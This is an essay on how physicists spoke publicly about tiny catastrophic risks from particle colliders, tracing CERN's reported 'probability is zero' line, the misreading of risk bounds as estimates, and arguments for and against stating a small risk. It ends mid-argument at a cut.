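# Saying "Zero" or "Very Low": How Scientists Speak About Tiny Risks of Catastrophe

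## How physicists came to say the risk was zero

In 2007 CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, was finishing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful particle accelerator ever built, and some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. That May, *The New Yorker* reported that Jos Engelen, then CERN's chief scientific officer, said officials there had been instructed to answer such fears by saying "that the probability is *zero*", rather than very small. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2017) cites the remark as a case of physicists coordinating their language to shape public debate.

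An absolute risk statement is a public statement that a harm cannot or will not happen, such as "The probability is zero." Scientists disagree about when, if ever, to make one. Some regard zero as the honest plain-language answer to a fear with no scientific basis. Others would admit a tiny risk and state its size, or would say what the evidence has ruled out and how firmly. Several times in about ten years, collider physicists had to choose among these ways of answering a fear that everyone would die.

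### Colliders and what people feared from them

A collider drives two beams of particles in opposite directions and makes them cross inside large detectors, where some of the particles collide. The energy of a collision turns into new particles, which physicists identify from the debris. The LHC's ring is 27 kilometres around. It mostly collides protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, but for part of the year it collides the much heavier nuclei of lead. The energy of one collision is tiny by everyday standards. *The LHC demystified or how to dispel misconceptions about the accelerator*, a 2007 article in CERN's staff bulletin, compared it to the energy of a dozen mosquitoes in flight. The collider is powerful because it concentrates that energy in a space far smaller than an atom.

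Three imagined disasters have dominated the debate. One is a microscopic black hole. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) explains that the LHC cannot make one under Einstein's theory of gravity, though some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space would allow it. Physicists expect such a hole to vanish almost instantly, but the fear is that it would settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

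A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a legal article, quotes the British astronomer Martin Rees describing the end result as a dense, inert sphere about a hundred metres across in place of the Earth.

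Vacuum decay would be even worse. Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or solid, and its present state may not be the most stable one. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might start a change that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues discuss this possibility in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

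The standard reply to all of these is the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, many of them more energetic than anything a collider produces. They have been striking the Moon, the stars and the planets for billions of years without destroying them.

### Brookhaven, 1999

An earlier scare hardly reached the public. In the 1970s physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California wondered whether collisions between heavy nuclei might create a superdense form of matter that would grow by absorbing whatever it touched. A small committee met for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that the accelerator would not form such matter. Its members saw no need for special precautions against what they called "the remote possibility" of this happening. They could use that phrase freely because they were writing for colleagues. Their one-page position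 paper is reprinted in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008). Few physicists ever saw the original, and the laboratory director's office could not find a copy when Kapusta asked for one.

That changed in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. In March, *Scientific American* ran an article about the machine that alarmed some readers. One of them, Walter Wagner, wrote that by his calculations RHIC lacked the energy to make a small black hole, but that they might be wrong. He asked, "Is the Brookhaven collider for certain below the threshold?"

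Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the July issue. He dismissed the black hole as "incredible". He then raised something Wagner had not asked about, "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions might produce strangelets. Wilczek added that strangelets, if they existed at all, would not be aggressive, and that here too a doomsday scenario was "not plausible".

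Wagner had asked for certainty and got an answer in the language of theoretical physics. Physicists call a possibility "respectable" if a serious person may spend time on it, and they use "not plausible" as a firm dismissal. To other readers, "respectable" sounds like a warning and "not plausible" sounds like a hedge. Kapusta doubts that the reply comforted any worried reader who was not a scientist.

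The newspapers soon had the story. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran an article under the title "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Its author quoted John Nelson, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, as finding it "astonishingly unlikely that there is any risk" and then adding, "but I could not prove it". (Kapusta told this story in an after-dinner talk on a Danube river boat in 2005, remarking that he did not know Nelson. A loud voice from near the bow announced that its owner was John Nelson and that the paper had misquoted him.)

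Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the disaster scenarios, and they reported in September. In the revised text of their review, Jaffe and colleagues judged the scenarios "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". They gave upper limits on the probability of a disaster during RHIC's lifetime, but they declined to say how low a limit ought to be and did not rest their case about strangelets on these limits. They pointed out that anyone willing to assume unusual enough physics can invalidate such a limit, and they thought ordinary physical reasoning was a better ground for confidence.

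Three theorists at CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), separately reached the same conclusion in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. They used the survival of the stars to set an upper limit on the danger from strangelets, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". They described their degree of confidence as "beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase from the criminal courts. Kent (2000) quotes that phrase among other reassurances in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, one of several works that disputed how the physicists had derived and presented their limits.

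The tone also bothered some physicists. In 2000 the Italian theorist Francesco Calogero wrote that most of the colleagues he had talked to seemed more concerned with the public-relations effect of their words than with complete objectivity. He added that he understood their motives. Johnson quotes the passage.

### How a ceiling became a chance

Rees restated the CERN theorists' result in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, telling readers that if RHIC ran for ten years, the risk of catastrophe was no more than 1 in 50 million. Ten years is one fifty-millionth of 500 million years. The words "no more than" are essential, because they make the figure an upper limit rather than an estimate of the risk.

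Suppose an urn holds white balls and perhaps some black ones. Someone draws a ball 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and never sees a black one. If 0.3% of the balls were black, this would happen only about one time in twenty, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. The draws therefore show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of the balls are black. This is a risk bound, an upper limit that evidence puts on a probability. The urn may still hold no black balls. Another 1,000 white draws would halve the limit without any change in the urn's contents.

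A risk estimate is a best judgement of the probability itself, and it requires other knowledge, such as who filled the urn and what balls they had. For the CERN theorists, the stars' survival was like a very long run of white balls. It let them put an upper limit on the danger, but they could not conclude from it that the danger was that large, or that there was any.

Kapusta illustrates the point with a lottery. If the odds on a ticket are 1 in 5 million, somebody will eventually win. But a disaster at RHIC is not guaranteed however long the machine runs, because the figure is a maximum for the chance that the laws of nature permit stable strangelets, that RHIC would create one, and that it would then grow without limit. Kapusta took the figure from the American judge Richard Posner, who had attributed to the same CERN theorists a maximum of 1 in 5 million for each year of running. Over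 ten years, that is a hundred times the figure in Rees's book, so even careful readers of the paper took different numbers from it.

On 1 May 2007 the BBC broadcast a documentary about the LHC in its science series *Horizon*. On the programme's website, the BBC wrote that, according to some scientists, there was "a 1 in 50 million chance" that experiments like the LHC would cause a catastrophe during ten years of operation. It invited visitors to vote on whether CERN should turn the machine on. In *Fears over factoids* (2007), the particle physicist Frank Close describes asking the producers where the figure came from. They named Rees's book, and Close found that Rees had reported the figure fairly. The BBC had dropped the words "no more than" and applied a limit on strangelets at RHIC to a different collider, in a programme about black holes. The producers had also left out the Brookhaven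 committee's much lower limit and a 2003 safety report on the LHC itself that CERN's press office had given them.

The slip matters most in a poll, because a poll asks people to weigh one thing against another. About 6.6 billion people were alive in 2007. If 1 in 50 million is the actual chance of killing all of them, the expected toll is about 130 deaths, which is a lot for an experiment with no practical purpose. If it is only an upper limit, the expected toll is at most 130 and could be zero. Johnson defends the first reading up to a point, because somebody deciding whether to allow an experiment may sensibly reason from the worst case. But that is a choice to be cautious, and voters could not tell from the BBC's wording that they were making it.

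### Avoiding the word "probability"

By then CERN had its own wording for the risk. In 2001 theorists had shown that, under certain assumptions, the LHC might make black holes after all, and CERN commissioned a safety study. In 2003 the study found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Close called this "as near as science can get to saying zero".

Engelen's reported instruction was to say that the risk was zero. He told *The New Yorker* that quantum theory gives a tiny probability even to absurd events, such as a pen dropping through a table, and that a physicist may casually tell the public that a probability is very small but "not identical to zero". The reporter noted that he then shrugged. The issue is dated 14 May, thirteen days after the *Horizon* broadcast. Long magazine articles take more time than that to report and edit, so CERN had probably settled on its answer before the BBC's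 poll. In Johnson's account, physicists had seen at RHIC what happened to published odds, so they recast the question as whether an experiment carries a risk or not. This also spared them from naming an acceptable chance of destroying the planet.

Others at CERN spoke openly about the policy among themselves. On 14 August 2008, four weeks before the LHC's first beam, the theorist John Ellis, who had helped write CERN's new safety review, gave a talk titled *The LHC is safe* in the laboratory's main auditorium. Johnson transcribed part of the discussion from CERN's video. A member of the audience said to Ellis, "I've noticed that, very wisely, you haven't pronounced the word 'probability'." Ellis answered, "Absolutely." The listener then explained that once someone states a probability, however small, critics can set it against a harm so enormous that running the machine looks like a poor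 choice.

Ellis then told the audience that the 1 in 50 million figure was circulating under Rees's name. He had contacted Rees and "extracted from him a statement that he'd never done an estimate" and did not believe there was any risk. Ellis said Rees had thus "gone over to the not-talking-about-probability mode". Ellis was keeping the statement in his mail until the issue came up again.

Rees's statement was hardly a recantation, though "extracted" makes it sound like one. He had indeed never made an estimate. The number in his book was other people's upper limit on the risk from another machine, as Close had pointed out a year before. Only the second half of the statement, that there is no risk, goes beyond what Rees had written. A similar sentence later appeared among the endorsements on CERN's web page *The safety of the LHC*. Rees's words there are "There is no risk", and CERN added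 "in LHC collisions" in brackets. CERN gave no date or source for the quotation, so it may or may not be the message that Ellis had kept.

Even in 2008, physicists did not avoid numbers entirely. Michelangelo Mangano, another CERN theorist, gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one) at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. That number is also easy to misread. Johnson explains in a note that it was the chance that a particular kind of star would have survived if the laws of nature allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. According to Johnson, physicists have never published a figure for the chance that the LHC would cause a disaster.

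### From "no risk of any significance" to "proof"

By the summer of 2008, CERN was under pressure to respond. Wagner, who wrote the 1999 letter, and his colleague Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting, as Physics World reported in *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008). Two papers presenting CERN's case appeared in June.

One was *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), a long technical study by Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Mangano. It concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Johnson observes that this wording allows for some danger, but an insignificant one. To call a risk negligible is to judge it too small to affect a decision, and that is a judgement of value as well as of fact. Somebody has to decide how large a risk would matter when the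 Earth could be lost, and Giddings and Mangano did not state the size they had in mind.

The other paper was a review by CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, which consisted of Ellis and four other physicists, including Mangano. Ellis and colleagues relied on the study by Giddings and Mangano for black holes, but their summary went further, saying that the holes "present no conceivable danger". A danger can be insignificant and still conceivable. In most of their study, Giddings and Mangano work out step by step how the danger could arise, and then show why the astronomical evidence is against it.

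The Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists that advises the representatives of CERN's member states, reviewed both papers next. Its four-page *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* now described the argument as "a much stronger safety proof", one "excluding any possibility" of danger from black holes. The report also considered the idea of stable, neutral black holes caught inside the Earth. Most experts dismiss it, the committee wrote, but "it is conceivable", and it might be dangerous if the holes grew fast enough. The committee then explained why observations of stars rule this out. Its reasoning is consistent, since one has to imagine a danger before one can exclude it, but the wording fits awkwardly with its full endorsement of a report that had called the danger inconceivable.

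On 5 September, five days before the first beam, CERN (2008) issued a press release in which its director-general, Robert Aymar, said that "any suggestion that it might present a risk is pure fiction". In the same release, Engelen called the LHC "perfectly safe" but did not use the word "zero".

The language became firmer with each step away from the calculations, while the evidence stayed the same. The documents differ more in their readers than in their timing. Giddings and Mangano were writing for physicists, the safety group for CERN's management, the committee for governments, and Aymar for the press. The dates do not quite fit a claim that grew over one summer, because the two papers came out in the same month, Mangano co-wrote both, and the safety group was in part repeating CERN's formula of 2003.

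It is hard to judge how much of this the instruction explains. The only evidence for it is one official's remark, as one reporter recorded it. The remark leaves open who gave the order, when, to which officials, and whether it was written down. The closest thing to written guidance is the staff bulletin article with the mosquitoes, which contains no probability and no advice to say the risk was zero. It suggested what employees could tell a neighbour who expected the LHC to turn the countryside "into a huge Emmental cheese". The article called such fears "pure fantasy", explained the cosmic-ray argument in plain words, and referred doubters to the full safety studies and an address where they could write to the physicists.

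In *Angels & Demons, Tom Hanks and Peter Higgs*, CERN's former head of communications, Gillies (2024), recalls that answering the black-hole story became almost a full-time job for his team, which kept pointing out how feeble the LHC is compared with the energies found in nature. He says his rule after the LHC broke down in September 2008 was to be "honest, open, trustworthy and timely". He mentions no instruction about calling the risk zero, though a short memoir might easily omit one.

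Ellis himself did not follow any such line consistently. At a conference in San Diego in February 2010, the journalist Dacey asked him whether physicists should stop discussing doomsday in terms of statistics and simply tell the media that there was no chance of it. In *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*, Dacey (2010) records his surprise at Ellis's reply: "I'm a scientist. We deal in probabilities." Eighteen months earlier, Ellis had accepted a colleague's praise for leaving out the word "probability".

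CERN still gives the public a yes-or-no answer. Its *FAQs* answer the question "Is the Large Hadron Collider dangerous?" with "No". They then give a short version of the cosmic-ray argument, but no probability.

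## The case for saying zero

Public relations played a part in CERN's flat "No", as Ellis's exchange with his colleague shows. But physicists and their allies have also defended such an answer in interviews, columns and blog posts. Their arguments, some better than others, concern how listeners interpret the answer, what accepted physics implies, what happens to any experiment once someone admits a chance that it could destroy the world, and how false alarms affect frightened people.

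### The pen and the dragons

Engelen's pen illustrates what physicists call tunnelling. In quantum mechanics a particle also behaves as a wave, and a little of the wave leaks through a barrier, so the particle may be found on the far side. Electrons tunnel all the time, but the chance falls steeply for heavier objects and thicker barriers. A rough textbook formula for the probability is exp(−2d√(2mE)/ħ), where d is the thickness of the barrier, m the object's mass, E the extra energy it would need to break through, and ħ a constant of nature so small that the exponent is a huge negative number for anything visible. For a ten-gram pen, a table two centimetres thick and a missing energy of one joule (about what it takes to lift an apple by a metre), the probability has more than 10³¹ zeros after the decimal point, far more than anyone could have written at a million a second since the Big Bang.

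Among physicists, "not identical to zero" is a correct description of a tiny chance, and nobody acts on it. Engelen's complaint, as Johnson quotes it, was about physicists making the same "casual remark" to the public. In ordinary conversation, people mention a possibility only if it is worth bearing in mind. A host who tells a guest that the soup is very unlikely to be poisonous is telling the truth, but the guest will wrongly conclude that poison is a real concern. On this view, the literally accurate answer misleads the public, and "zero" conveys the risk better.

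Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist in Princeton, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2008, when *The New York Times* covered the Hawaii lawsuit. *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator* (2008), a blog post at the City University of New York, reproduces the passage. Arkani-Hamed said of the worries about the death of the Earth or the universe, "Neither has any merit." He added that quantum physics gives almost anything some probability, including a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up".

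Some listeners do hear careful phrases as warnings. In *Will Physicists Destroy the World?*, the retired sociologist Lloyd Lueptow (2009) presented physicists' reassurances, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "no risk of any significance", as signs that nobody could be certain the collider was harmless. He also cites the columnist Gail Collins. When a physicist told her that the probability of destroying the world was "totally minuscule", she replied in print that she would like "something more conservative". This is the reaction Engelen feared, though two examples prove little and only experiments can show how common it is.

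Johnson has the best objection. "The quantum dragon is a straw man," he writes, because no critic wanted to stop the LHC over a generic quantum chance of disaster. The critics were worried about black holes, which published theories allowed the collider to make, and they thought nobody had a good way to rule out that one would destroy the planet. Johnson compares the dragon argument to defending tobacco by saying that a cigarette has some quantum chance of turning into a tiny stick of dynamite, which has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. He thinks the argument was slippery because the language of particle physics made it seem especially relevant to particle accelerators. Newspapers and bloggers still repeated the dragon argument, which Johnson counts as a clear public-relations victory.

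Johnson is right about what the critics feared. Anyone who accepts quantum mechanics can calculate the pen's chance and will find it too small to matter. The dispute over black holes was about which laws of physics hold, so that calculation can't settle it.

Engelen could reply that he never offered the pen as evidence of safety. Suppose a physicist has already concluded, on other grounds, that the collider will not make anything dangerous. The pen example explains why this physicist still avoids the word "impossible" among colleagues, and why the public should not read anything into that. This is a fair defence, but it means the example only shows how to put a verdict into plain words and gives no reason to believe it. Arkani-Hamed's dragons are harder to defend this way, because they appeared in an article about a lawsuit over specific dangers, where readers would naturally take them as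 an answer to the plaintiffs.

### If accepted physics is right

A stronger reason for saying zero is that a strangelet disaster may be impossible. Quantum mechanics gives a small probability to unlikely events that the laws of nature allow, but none to the creation of something that cannot exist. If nature has no stable, negatively charged strangelets, no number of collisions will produce one, and the chance of such a disaster is zero. The dragons were therefore an unfortunate example, since they suggest a small chance where the physicists' own theory gives none.

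Adrian Kent, the Cambridge physicist who criticized the safety papers on RHIC, grants this point. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* he writes that if current theoretical understanding is correct, "the risk is indeed precisely zero".

A small probability of catastrophe would include the chance that the laws of nature permit a dangerous object at all, as Kapusta's contrast with a lottery showed. That part measures physicists' ignorance and is not a hazard in the usual sense, because the laws already either permit such an object or rule it out. Putting that chance at one in a billion does not mean that one collider in a billion will destroy its planet, since either every sufficiently powerful collider poses the danger or none does.

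In *Unknown unknowns*, a column for *Physics World*, the philosopher Robert Crease (2016) distinguishes two kinds of probability. "Established" probabilities rest on sound principles and on records of how often things happen, as with coin tosses, lotteries and human mortality. "Fictive or subjective" probabilities come from assuming certain principles and starting conditions and working out what might follow, without knowing whether the principles are sound or having data from similar experiments. Crease thinks it would be folly to act on the second kind. He was answering Peter Reynosa, a San Francisco poet and painter who had argued in the *Huffington Post* that "unknown unknowns" made the LHC a danger to the world. Crease replied that someone could concoct a theory of insanity in which poetry and painting have a non-zero probability of driving people to mass murder, but nobody would ban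 poets because of it.

At least one published estimate of a catastrophic risk was probably made up. In 1959 a magazine reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, had been ready to call off the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation. The wartime study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere argued from established physics that it would not, and gave no basis for calculating odds. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had taken part in the work, about the figure. Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head", that it was "far, far too large", and that the study did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities.

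Close describes "no basis for any conceivable threat" as the nearest that science can get to zero. If that phrase still sounds like a hedge, a spokesman who says "zero" is only conveying how strong it is. Close also complains that the BBC used only half of a theory. He argues that the theory that allows a collider to make tiny black holes also predicts that they evaporate, so anyone who mentions the first part has to mention the second.

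All of this is conditional, and in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent explains why physicists may be poor judges of whether the condition holds. They often drop a hypothesis that has at best a 1% chance of being right, and they hardly ever take seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses. Three independent 1% chances multiply to one in a million. So when physicists choose what to work on, they may reasonably treat one in a million as zero, which can be very different from what the public means by zero. When the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe, Kent writes, even that probability of error is "far from negligible, indeed alarmingly high".

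Crease's rule also excludes too much. People often have to act on probabilities without a record of similar cases, for example when engineers launch a new type of rocket or doctors first try a drug on a human being. If such probabilities never counted, people could not take a danger into account until it had done its damage at least once, which would be too late if the damage were the end of the world. The LHC is also not quite like the example of the poets. Crease imagines somebody concocting the theory about poets, whereas physicists had published calculations of how many black holes the collider would make under certain assumptions. One pair calculated about one a second.

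The physicist Lawrence Krauss, whose rebuttal appeared alongside Lueptow's article, has a partial answer. He points out that such calculations explore hypothetical possibilities and are not forecasts. He also says that not knowing much about the universe at its extremes does not mean physicists know little overall. To exclude a disaster, they need to be right about a few relevant parts of physics, and some of these have passed many tests, which reduces the doubt but does not remove it. This second argument therefore supports saying that there is no risk if accepted physics holds, but CERN's officials left out that condition.

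### When the stake is the whole world

The listener who praised Ellis for avoiding the word "probability" had a third argument in mind, that no probability seems small enough once somebody multiplies it by the loss of the whole world. Kent calculates that if ten billion people are alive at any time, each for a hundred years, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, its destruction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, nearly all of them in the future. Even a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, one in a million billion, would then give an expected loss of a hundred lives, and no government would permit a physics experiment that was certain to kill a hundred people.

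De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists who had calculated the bound for RHIC, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent cites the remark as a warning against trusting physicists on risk analysis. The multiplication is standard practice, but De Rújula may have been reacting to where it can lead, since some opponents of the LHC demanded zero risk. Lueptow wrote that with the whole planet at stake, "the only acceptable risk is zero", though elsewhere in the same article he would have accepted "virtually zero". Krauss called the demand for zero risk a recipe for ending scientific discovery, because nobody can be sure of the outcome of a real experiment beforehand.

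The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Better safe than sorry*, made the same point with a parody. He demanded that CERN start the LHC as soon as possible and keep it running until somebody proved it completely safe to turn off. He wrote that nobody could rule out that aliens would arrive next year and enslave humanity for being so primitive that it had not yet produced a Higgs boson. Nor could anyone rule out that a lump of antimatter was heading for Earth and that only knowledge from the LHC could deflect it. The mere possibility of doom is as good a reason to require the experiment as to forbid it. Stephen Hawking made a similar claim seriously, and Johnson quotes him calling the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out".

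Crease extends the argument to everyday life. If people may appeal to harms that nobody has ruled out, they can say "After all, you never know!" and ask for a ban on mobile phones, which might cause cancer, or on genetically modified crops, which might cause disease.

James Miller, who had written one of the articles that Aaronson was mocking, replied under the post. He accused Aaronson of attacking a straw man and asked what evidence there was that most critics would stop the LHC for any probability above zero. Aaronson answered that he was objecting instead to the critics' assumption, made without evidence, that the world was more likely to end with the collider running than without it. When the economist Robin Hanson pressed him in the comments, Aaronson agreed that immediate destruction was more likely with the collider running, but said he had no idea whether the same was true of destruction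 by 2100.

That is a good reply to people who want to ban the experiment, but it does not justify saying "zero". Aaronson wrote that both probabilities were above zero. Kent partly agrees with the reasoning. He accepts that a discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives and that this chance could offset a very small risk. He adds that weighing harms against benefits cannot show that a risk is negligible. It can only show that the risk is worth taking, and people who are told that the risk is zero never get to consider whether it is.

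Kent also doubts that strict standards would stop normal life. When critics called his proposals impossibly utopian, he answered "Maybe" but asked for specific examples of activities that nobody could make safe enough. He thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the risk bound for RHIC. If nobody could apply a strict policy consistently, he argued, people could change it then.

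A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, went to court because she feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. She wanted the German government to make the laboratory limit its collisions to energies that older machines had already reached. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), held that where an experiment might cause harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, it must be possible to "practically exclude" that harm given the state of science and technology. If experts discuss an intelligible way the harm could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state has to take precautions or stay out of the project.

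But the judges limited this duty. In their view, beyond reasonable doubts, nobody can ever exclude some hypothetical chains of cause and effect with absolute certainty, and all citizens must bear that residual risk as part of living in a scientific society. Otherwise, they wrote, large experiments in basic research would hardly be possible. They also declined to make the majority of physicists disprove every theory whose supporters claim only that nobody has disproved it. They dismissed the complaint because the woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", in AFP's translation (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010).

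The court shared the worry that an unlimited appeal to possibility would forbid everything, but it answered that worry without calling the risk zero, by distinguishing doubts that oblige a government to act from doubts that do not. A defender of zero could object that judges have many pages to explain themselves while a press officer has one sentence, and that a headline reading "End of the world practically excluded" would not calm anybody. That is true, but the case for zero then depends again on how listeners interpret words. The multiplication argument adds a motive for avoiding a number but does not make the number wrong.

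### What a false alarm does

The fourth argument, and the most humane, is that frightening people about a danger that does not exist does real harm. The start-up of the LHC in September 2008 frightened many. Gillies remembers lawsuits, death threats and calls to shut CERN down. He also mentions reports that schools closed that day so that children could be with their parents if the world ended, but he does not name a school or a country, so these remain unconfirmed. A few months later, Chalmers (2009) interviewed him for *CERN: the view from inside* and asked whether the scare had helped or hindered the laboratory. Gillies described callers who were "genuinely worried about the end of the world" and wanted to know to whom CERN was accountable, and said it made him "somewhat angry".

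*Discover*, citing the *Telegraph*, described tearful calls to the press office and an angry letter that read, "You are evil and dangerous and you are going to destroy the world." The physicist Brian Cox said that Wilczek, whose letter had brought strangelets into the RHIC debate nine years earlier, was among those who received death threats. TechRadar's *Scientists get death threats from idiots over possible apocalypse* reports Cox's remark second-hand, from the *Telegraph*.

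The worst report came from India. On 10 September 2008, the day of the first beam, Reuters (carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn) reported that a 16-year-old girl in Madhya Pradesh had killed herself. Police confirmed the death. Her father linked it to the LHC, saying on local television that she had been watching doomsday predictions on the news and had asked relatives about the world ending that day. The family had tried to reassure her. Later that year, in Down To Earth's *A momentous bang*, Shobhit Mahajan, a physicist at the University of Delhi, blamed Indian satellite channels for the scare and for at least one student's suicide, but he gave no new evidence. The father may well be right, but his account cannot establish why she took her own life, and suicide rarely has a single cause. There is better evidence of wider fear, since Reuters also described thousands of people in eastern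 India hurrying to temples to pray and fast.

These events show that the alarm did harm, but not that saying zero prevents such harm. By September 2008, CERN had been denying any danger for years, and the same Reuters story repeated its phrase "pure fiction", but the news channels still ran their doomsday discussions. Supporters of the flat denial can answer that a published probability would have made things worse, as the BBC's poll suggests, because it would have given the channels a number to put on the screen. That is plausible, but it cannot be tested.

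A flat denial can also turn into contempt for people who still ask. Cox told the *Radio Times* that the doomsday stories came from "a small group of nutters", and he used a ruder word for anyone who believed them. A post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog objected that several of the author's colleagues thought the very slim possibility of disaster worth taking seriously, and that ridicule drives intelligent people away from serious questions. Cox later published a response. Other physicists took more trouble. In *Talking About LHC Safety*, for example, Sean Carroll (2008) worked out a reply for people asking in good faith.

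With hindsight, Gillies did not wish that CERN had denied the danger more firmly. He told Chalmers that the scare had worried many people but had "ultimately" helped by generating interest. In his slides for *Angels, Demons and Black Holes*, a talk in Valencia, Gillies (2013) wrote that CERN "played it low key" at first. He would rather have handled the black holes as CERN had handled Dan Brown's novel *Angels & Demons*, in which thieves steal antimatter from the laboratory to blow up the Vatican. CERN had responded to the novel with a playful web page that separated fact from fiction. He also wished that physicists elsewhere had spoken up sooner, because it was "one thing for CERN to say everything is safe".

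## The case for admitting a small risk and stating its size

Kapusta doubted that physicists' careful phrases had comforted anybody, yet he ended his own article with one. He wrote that he did not believe experiments at the LHC would end the world, "but I cannot prove it". The *Sunday Times* had attributed almost the same words to John Nelson. Readers learn from such a sentence that a physicist sees some chance of disaster, but they have to guess whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion trillion.

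Kent, Calogero and the judge Richard Posner thought scientists owed the public a risk estimate, or at least a risk bound, and that people outside physics should have a say in whether the risk is acceptable. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson gave the simplest reason for wanting a number. They wrote in *Nature* in 1999 that the word "unlikely" could not calm fears of a total disaster "however many times it is repeated", and that it was reassuring that somebody had calculated the risks. Calogero quotes them in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), but he thought the calculations were weaker than they suggested.

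### Why a probability of zero never changes

Part of the case is logical. In Bayesian statistics, a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something, and Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change that belief. The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, suggested that probabilities of zero are "in a sense, unreasonable". He called the advice to avoid them Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

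Suppose a physicist gives a probability of one in a million to the idea that collisions can make a dangerous strangelet. A detector then records a track that would certainly appear if the idea were true and would appear only one time in a thousand if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

0.000001 × 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. A second, independent track of the same kind raises it to about one half, and a third to 99.9%. A colleague who starts at zero has a zero on top of the fraction and gets zero every time, after three tracks or three million. Lindley's advice was to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". Otherwise, he wrote in a passage that Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces, astronauts could come back with samples of the cheese and leave the sceptic unmoved.

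Physicists have changed their minds about colliders. In 2001, for example, theorists found that the LHC might make black holes after all. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, treats this as a classic example of an unforeseen possibility emerging. The safety study that followed would have been pointless to anyone who really put the risk at zero.

Cromwell's rule allows a probability of zero only for something that logic alone can show to be false, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains. Scientists who follow it can therefore say that there is no risk if accepted theory is right, but not that there is no risk at all. Observation cannot show that the risk is zero either, because it only sets an upper limit, and Kent adds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that such a limit is no more certain than the assumptions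 behind it.

Still, the rule only covers what people should believe. A physicist who privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻³⁰ follows it, and may still answer "no" when a worried neighbour asks whether one could happen. The rule also doesn't help anyone decide how small a probability should be.

Calogero approached that question from the same starting point as Engelen. He wrote that every act of a person's life, including each breath, has some non-zero probability of causing the end of the world. He concluded that people who insist on zero probability are asking for the impossible, so somebody has to decide what probability is small enough.

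### From a ceiling to 120 deaths

Kent thought that nobody had seriously examined this question, and he tried to answer it in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He began with the CERN theorists' main ceiling for ten years of running RHIC, which was 2 in 100 million. About 6 billion people were alive, and

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

The ceiling therefore allows for an expected 120 deaths. The arithmetic is trivial, but it depends on several choices that physics cannot make.

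One cautious way to deal with this uncertainty is to treat the ceiling on the risk as if it were the risk itself. Kent says that the true risk may be zero, but he argues that someone who relies on the ceiling alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. If they would not, the ceiling is not enough to reassure them.

Another choice is to count a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent derives this from two common principles of risk analysis. The first is that people are usually averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit from them. The second is that a disaster that kills a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as one that kills a single person. Most people would probably accept both principles, but they are still value judgments. Someone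 who cared only about the chance that anybody would die would find 1 in 50 million very reassuring.

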